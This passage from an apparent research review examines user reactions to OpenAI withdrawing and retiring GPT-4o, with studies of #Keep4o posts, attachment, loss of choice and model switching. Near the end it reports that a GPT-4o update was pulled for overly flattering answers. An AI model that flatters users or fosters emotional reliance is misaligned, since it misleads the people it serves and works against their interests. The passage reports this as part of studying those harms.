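The argument for a loop is also incomplete, because a new version could change what people type simply by answering differently, which would be a one-way effect. To show a loop, researchers would also need evidence that what people wrote to the old version had shaped the new one. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing part of this from outside the companies, with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

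### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users at once, whatever their individual tastes. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and GPT-4o returned as an option.

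When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it explained that it had earlier brought the model back because some paying subscribers said they needed more time to move important work, such as developing creative ideas, and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth.

Users' posts describe similar losses. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13% mentioned depending on the model for work or other tasks, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Some people had spent a long time learning how to get good results from GPT-4o, much as people in the human-robot experiments learned how their partner behaved, and the switch made that effort useless.

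Many users also objected to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The group is small and a post's wording can't show what caused the anger, but the pattern suggests that some of the harm came from how OpenAI made the change.

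Users complained about more than attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Wu's larger study of 61,846 posts up to March 2026 also found people discussing whether the replacement was adequate and how OpenAI had managed the change.

These studies show that the harms occur but not how common they are. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and both studies covered only participants in the hashtag protest, which users who didn't mind the new model had no reason to join.

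After GPT-4o returned, OpenAI still didn't always keep people on the model they had picked. Wu reports that in September 2025 a company executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it when they sought that support.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It wrote that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day, which is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. That figure counts only people who selected a model that was no longer the default, so it probably understates how many would have preferred it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that protests resumed, partly because people found the newer model cold.

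Someone's preference for GPT-4o after more than a year of use isn't good evidence that it was the right model for them. In the DeepMind trial, people felt closer to the chatbot with every session whether or not it had any information about them, so attachment can grow without a good fit. GPT-4o could also please people in ways that didn't serve them. OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025 because its answers had become too flattering, and later listed less emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5.

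The simulation by Fradkin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how GPT-4o compares with other models when users have no history with it. When the service could pick the best of ten models' answers for each user and prompt, it picked GPT-4o's only 3.1% of the time. The simulated users had never built a routine or a friendship with the model, so the figure doesn't measure what the protesters said they had lost.

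OpenAI offered steering as a substitute for the old model. It said the newer models had better personalities, a choice of base styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This may be enough for people who mainly liked the old model's tone. Others, like the user in Lai's study who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," saw their companion as inseparable from the model.

Moving to a newer model did not give people lasting stability either. Improvements in the GPT-5.1 models had helped to justify retiring GPT-4o, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists the newer models as retired on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Organisations got somewhat more time because, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities can turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt their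 work.
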